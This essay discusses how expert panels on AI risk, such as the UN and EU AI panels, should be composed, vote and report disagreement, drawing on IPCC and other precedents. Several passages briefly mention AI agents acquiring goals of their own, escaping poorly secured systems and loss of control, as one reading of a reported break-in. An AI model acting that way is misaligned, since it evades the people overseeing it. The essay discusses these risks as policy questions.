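Discussion is unlikely to correct a lopsided panel. Members who mostly agree at the start are likely to agree more strongly at the end, while deeply divided members may move very little, even after eight weeks of good argument. An appointing body therefore has reason to choose members for what they can add to the discussion, since it can't count on them to reach agreement.

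Each main position should have at least two members, so that a dissenter has an ally and the arguments for each position are more likely to come up. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in the 1980s that groups spend most of their time on what everyone already knows. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all twelve members know then has a 99% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows and 51% for a fact that two know.

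A larger panel can hold more such pairs, but each member has less time to speak. In six hours of discussion, 12 people can speak for half an hour each, while 40 people get nine minutes each. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* describes another drawback. Members want the committee to reach the right answer, but they also want to avoid having voted for the wrong one themselves. On a committee of 11 whose members are equally likely to vote either way, each member has about a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. On a committee of 41 the chance is about 13%, so members have more reason to vote for whatever will be easiest to defend later. A body as large as the UN's panel of 40 would do better to discuss each question in groups of about a dozen, with both camps in every group.

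Candidates could also write the best case for the view they reject, and someone who holds that view could mark it. This identifies people who will answer the argument their opponents actually make. It won't produce consensus, because the participants in the adversarial collaboration could write such a case and still disagreed.

Members should write down their estimates and reasons before the first meeting and again, privately, after the last. If the median moves from 5% to 12%, the chair can ask which argument or evidence moved it. If members can name one that was new to them, they have probably learned something from the discussion. If nobody can, the panel may only have polarized, and the first estimates deserve at least as much weight as the last. Any formal vote should be simultaneous, with reasons given afterwards, and members should know this before the discussion starts. In Chan and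 Markou's explanation, people have a reason to question their colleagues only if they know they won't hear anyone else's vote before casting their own.

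## How a divided panel should report

If members' private estimates still differ after the last meeting, the panel has to decide what to publish. The rule it follows also affects how much each appointment matters, because one stubborn member can set the panel's answer under some rules and barely change it under others.

### Who decides under each rule

Suppose eleven members estimate the chance that AI agents will cause a disaster within ten years. Their answers, in order, are 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The panel wants to finish the sentence "The chance is at least ...".

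| Rule | What the panel can publish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | At least 0.1% | The most sceptical member |
| Majority vote | At least 5% | The member in the middle |
| Majority vote with a minority statement | At least 5%, with the case for a lower figure | The middle member, but dissenters write their own case |
| The whole spread | All eleven estimates | Whoever writes the summary |

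Replacing the most sceptical member with someone who says 1% would raise the published figure tenfold under full consensus but would not change it under majority vote. Replacing the middle member with someone who says 10% would double the majority figure but leave the consensus figure unchanged.

The wording of the question matters too. If the sentence began "The chance is at most ...", requiring full consensus would let the most worried member set the figure at 30%. In practice, worried members can refuse to sign a report that mentions only 0.1%, so the panel may settle on something like "a serious risk that is hard to quantify". Everyone can accept that wording because it leaves open which of them is right.

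A minority statement is a published account of the views of panel members who do not accept the main conclusion. It makes a seat on the panel worth having even for someone certain to lose the vote, provided they can write a good argument.

When a panel publishes every estimate, no member has a deciding vote, but whoever writes the summary gains influence. That person could accurately lead with the median of 5%, the average of about 9% or the highest estimate of 30%, so the panel should choose its headline measure before it collects the estimates. Readers will also count the members on each side. If officials gave two camps equal seats to ensure a good argument, the report has to explain this, or readers may conclude that the profession is equally divided.

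### The EU panel's two thresholds

On the EU's 60-member Scientific Panel, a formal alert about a model needs 31 votes and a request for company information needs 20. Suppose 25 members think a new model is dangerous and the other 35 do not. Those 25 can authorise a request for information, but they need six more votes to issue an alert. The European Commission's regulation requires a majority of all members for an alert, so anyone who is absent in effect votes against it.

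Even the power to investigate is limited. Only the rapporteur for a task can make the request, so the 25 need a rapporteur who agrees with them. Most of the members whose votes the 25 need can't read the company's answers, even if those answers are alarming.

Suppose the camp has 25 seats and each of the other 35 members has an independent 10% chance of being persuaded. The camp would then get the six more votes it needs about 13% of the time. With 27 seats, it would need only four of the remaining 33 members and would succeed about 42% of the time. The two extra seats would not affect its power to request information, which it already had. If the camp kept 25 seats but each opponent had a 20% chance of being persuaded, it would succeed about 73% of the time. An appointing body that wants the panel to respond to new evidence should therefore consider how open-minded members are as well as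 which camp they belong to.

The Commission justifies the higher threshold by saying that an alert could have implications for the company. That is a reasonable concern, although the AI Office can close an alert without acting. If 20 members could send an alert, the office might also receive so many that it stopped taking them seriously. But the Commission's regulation doesn't provide for minority statements, so the public might never learn that 25 experts had wanted to warn about a model. The Commission could keep the threshold at 31 and let any 20 members publish a statement when an alert fails.

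The 25 can also raise their concerns in another way. If three members ask for a hearing with outside parties, the chair may arrange for one, and the Commission must publish its conclusions.

The regulation also allows the panel to adopt a "silence procedure", which normally means that a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Members too busy to respond would then help a proposal pass instead of blocking it. The procedure is convenient for routine business but would be a poor way to approve an alert, because a silent member may simply not have read the document.

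### How the IPCC words its findings

IPCC authors have a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can also estimate a probability, they use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
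| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

This vocabulary lets authors who disagree publish a finding without settling their dispute. In 2021 they wrote that they could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and they assigned the finding low confidence. Authors could accept that wording whether they feared such a rise or thought it far-fetched.

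Readers often misunderstand probability terms such as "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in 24 countries that people took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A confidence level on its own can hide the reason for doubt. Low confidence may mean that there are few studies, which calls for more research, or that good studies conflict, in which case readers need to see both sides.

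Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this procedure with securing political support from 195 governments. They also warn that it is slow, brings political negotiation into a scientific summary, and may affect what the summary emphasises or softens.

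Any government can hold up a sentence, but the authors attend the session and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments can therefore remove a true statement more easily than they can insert a false one. In Berlin in 2014, they removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from a summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. Such deletions aren't typical. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) found that summaries generally grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval, but shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree.

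Some early proposals for an AI panel would also have involved governments. Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that the UN produce reports with deep participation by member states, to give the science political legitimacy. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford plan, proposed a council of states that could amend the text and add footnotes of dissent. A footnote has an advantage over line-by-line approval because it leaves the scientists' sentence intact and shows readers that someone objected. The power to amend would have weakened this protection. The UN gave governments no power to approve its panel's findings, so the panel's members have to show where they disagree.

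### Whether consensus makes reports too cautious

Critics say consensus pulls a panel towards the least dramatic statement its members can accept. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The figures left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the panel thought the published research gave no basis for an estimate. A reader who missed this explanation could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued the same year that the drive for consensus often leads panels to play down this kind of uncertainty.

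Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found that climate scientists had underestimated several effects of warming more often than they had exaggerated them. They suggested that scientists err "on the side of least drama", partly because their profession values restraint. If so, changing a panel's voting rule would only partly correct this bias.

The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked, and the world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The glacier error came from poor checking, but it shows that a consensus procedure doesn't always remove an alarming claim.

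Experts can also be too cautious when nobody requires them to agree, as both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about the pace of AI progress. To isolate the effect of consensus, researchers would have to give similar panels the same evidence and require only some of them to agree on a text. The IPCC's record can't provide that comparison, but it does show that a panel can agree on its main range and still mention a worse outcome, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2021.

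### How the AI reports handle disagreement

The mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The disclaimer to its preliminary report (2026) describes a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had smoothed over its disputes, though they slightly misquoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording allows members to disagree but doesn't show whether any did. Readers can't tell if two members rejected one minor claim or half the panel doubted a central one.

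The panel reports disagreement much more openly on some subjects than on others. On economics, it gives forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. The lowest have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while intermediate ones have it adding 5% to 7% to economic output. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. But in its section on AI agents, the panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more agency, without mentioning there that experts disagree about how large this risk is. Economists have published competing numbers that a panel can quote, which may explain part of the difference, though surveys and forecasting projects have produced numbers for AI catastrophe too.

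Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about the same dispute in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly": some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, so a government reading the report knows which facts to watch.

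The wish to show disagreement goes back to the 2024 interim edition, which the UK government introduced as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The 2026 wording is vague, because "some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a split of 95 to 5. Bengio and colleagues could have added survey figures, with a warning about who had answered the surveys.

In its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a third approach and set two readings side by side, one about neglected cybersecurity and the other about agents with goals of their own. The panel did not report in its summary how many members favour each reading or how likely they think it is. Both readings can be true, since an agent with goals of its own could escape more easily from a badly secured system.

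In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They would put more weight on the companies' legal liability and on failures of oversight. The panel covered part of this, since poor cybersecurity is a failure of oversight and the summary recommends independent scrutiny. But security experts and alignment researchers may both treat the break-in as a technical problem, so a panel that reports their disagreement accurately can still leave out what a lawyer would have said.

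The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN brief also define loss of control differently. The report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The UN brief requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An expert could give the first a low probability and the second a high one without contradiction. Bengio and colleagues also wrote their report before the break-in, and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Some of the difference in tone between the documents may therefore come from new evidence or a different definition, even though the same person led both groups.

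Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to state what level of agreement counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and adopt calibrated language. If it did, it could write a sentence like this one, whose numbers are invented: "Of 40 members, 24 think it likely that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, 10 think it unlikely, and 6 think the evidence too weak to judge." Readers would learn more from that sentence than from the disclaimer, and members could sign it without giving up their views.

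### Whether a panel should aim for consensus

One argument for consensus is that governments need something stable to act on. Velasco and colleagues argue that without scientific agreement about what AI is and what it can do, countries will keep scrapping and rewriting their policies. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described an early stage of science in which many theories compete and researchers have not agreed on ground rules. Research on AI catastrophe seems to be at a similar stage. But in Kuhn's account, scientists leave that stage when one approach proves better at solving problems, and a committee can't make that happen by negotiating the wording of a report.

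A better argument for aiming for consensus is that it makes members answer each other's objections. The jury studies suggest that a majority may stop listening once it has enough votes to win. If every member has to accept the text, the majority can't ignore an objection.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore reject unanimity as the standard. They argue that a panel's authority comes from the quality of its deliberation, which improves when there is a minority that the other members have to take seriously. They propose "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree on what to let stand as the group's position, though some still disagree with it. The dissenters can confirm that the others heard and answered their case, and the panel reports how far its members really agree.

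Their proposal also makes agreement more informative. Suppose members are free to dissent, and a panel is unanimous 50% of the time when a claim is true but only 5% of the time when it is false. If the claim started at even odds, unanimity raises its probability to 91%. Now suppose the rules pressure members to agree, and the panel is unanimous 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Unanimity is then more common, but it raises the probability only to 60%.

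Deliberative acceptance depends on dissenters believing that the process was fair. A member who believes the appointing body packed the panel has no reason to let the majority's text stand, so deliberative acceptance can't make up for a bad choice of members.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health held on medical questions from 1977 to 2013. At each one, panellists who had taken no public side listened to specialists, then wrote a joint statement within a few days, sometimes working through the night. Solomon found that the conferences usually took place after researchers had already agreed. They helped spread an accepted conclusion but seldom resolved a live controversy. She also argues that discussion under pressure to agree can produce groupthink, and that combining people's separate judgements may work better.

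Solomon's findings give reason to doubt that an AI panel would end the dispute over catastrophe. They are a weaker objection to having a panel, because its report can still be useful if it explains the dispute. A doctor treating a patient needs a recommendation, but a government can act on a range of estimates, for example by requiring tests that would be worth their cost at a 1% risk.

### When opponents exploit dissent

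Publishing dissent gives interested parties something to quote. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product", and an AI company that opposed a new rule could likewise use a minority statement to create doubt. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy.

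Opponents can overturn a panel's advice without a minority report. In January 1997 a medical consensus conference declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties, and two of its members wrote a minority report in favour of screening. The US Senate backed screening by 98 votes to 0, and in March the National Cancer Institute recommended it. But the institute's director had criticised the panel's conclusion as soon as it came out, so the political reaction would probably have happened without the minority report.

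The main reply to the fear of exploitation is that hidden dissent, once discovered, damages trust in a panel more than open dissent does. British ministers spent years assuring the public that beef was safe during the mad cow epidemic. In March 1996 they announced that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. The official inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed and had less confidence in government statements about risk. This case involved hidden uncertainty rather than a suppressed minority, and nobody knows how many panels have kept their disagreements secret. But a panel of 40 or 60 people who disagree about AI, many of them used to speaking in public, is unlikely to keep a serious dispute secret for long.

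A panel that states its uncertainty precisely also seems to lose little trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. This suggests that saying "three of our 40 members disagree, for these reasons" would reduce trust less than saying "some experts disagree".

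A panel should settle the rules for minority statements before it knows who will need them. In 2001 the British government set up a committee on the dangers of radioactive particles inside the body and deliberately included both campaigners and their opponents. Two of its twelve members rejected the final report in 2004. The committee left out their dissenting text after lawyers warned that members could be sued over it, and the two published it themselves. The public got two rival reports, and the dissenters could say that the committee had refused to print their case.

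An AI panel could avoid this by guaranteeing space for any dissent that at least two members sign. The dissent should state how many members signed it, identify the finding they reject and cite their evidence. The majority's reply and the members' declarations of interests should appear on the same page. A company could still quote the dissent, but journalists could look up how many members supported it, whether they had ties to the company, and how their colleagues answered.
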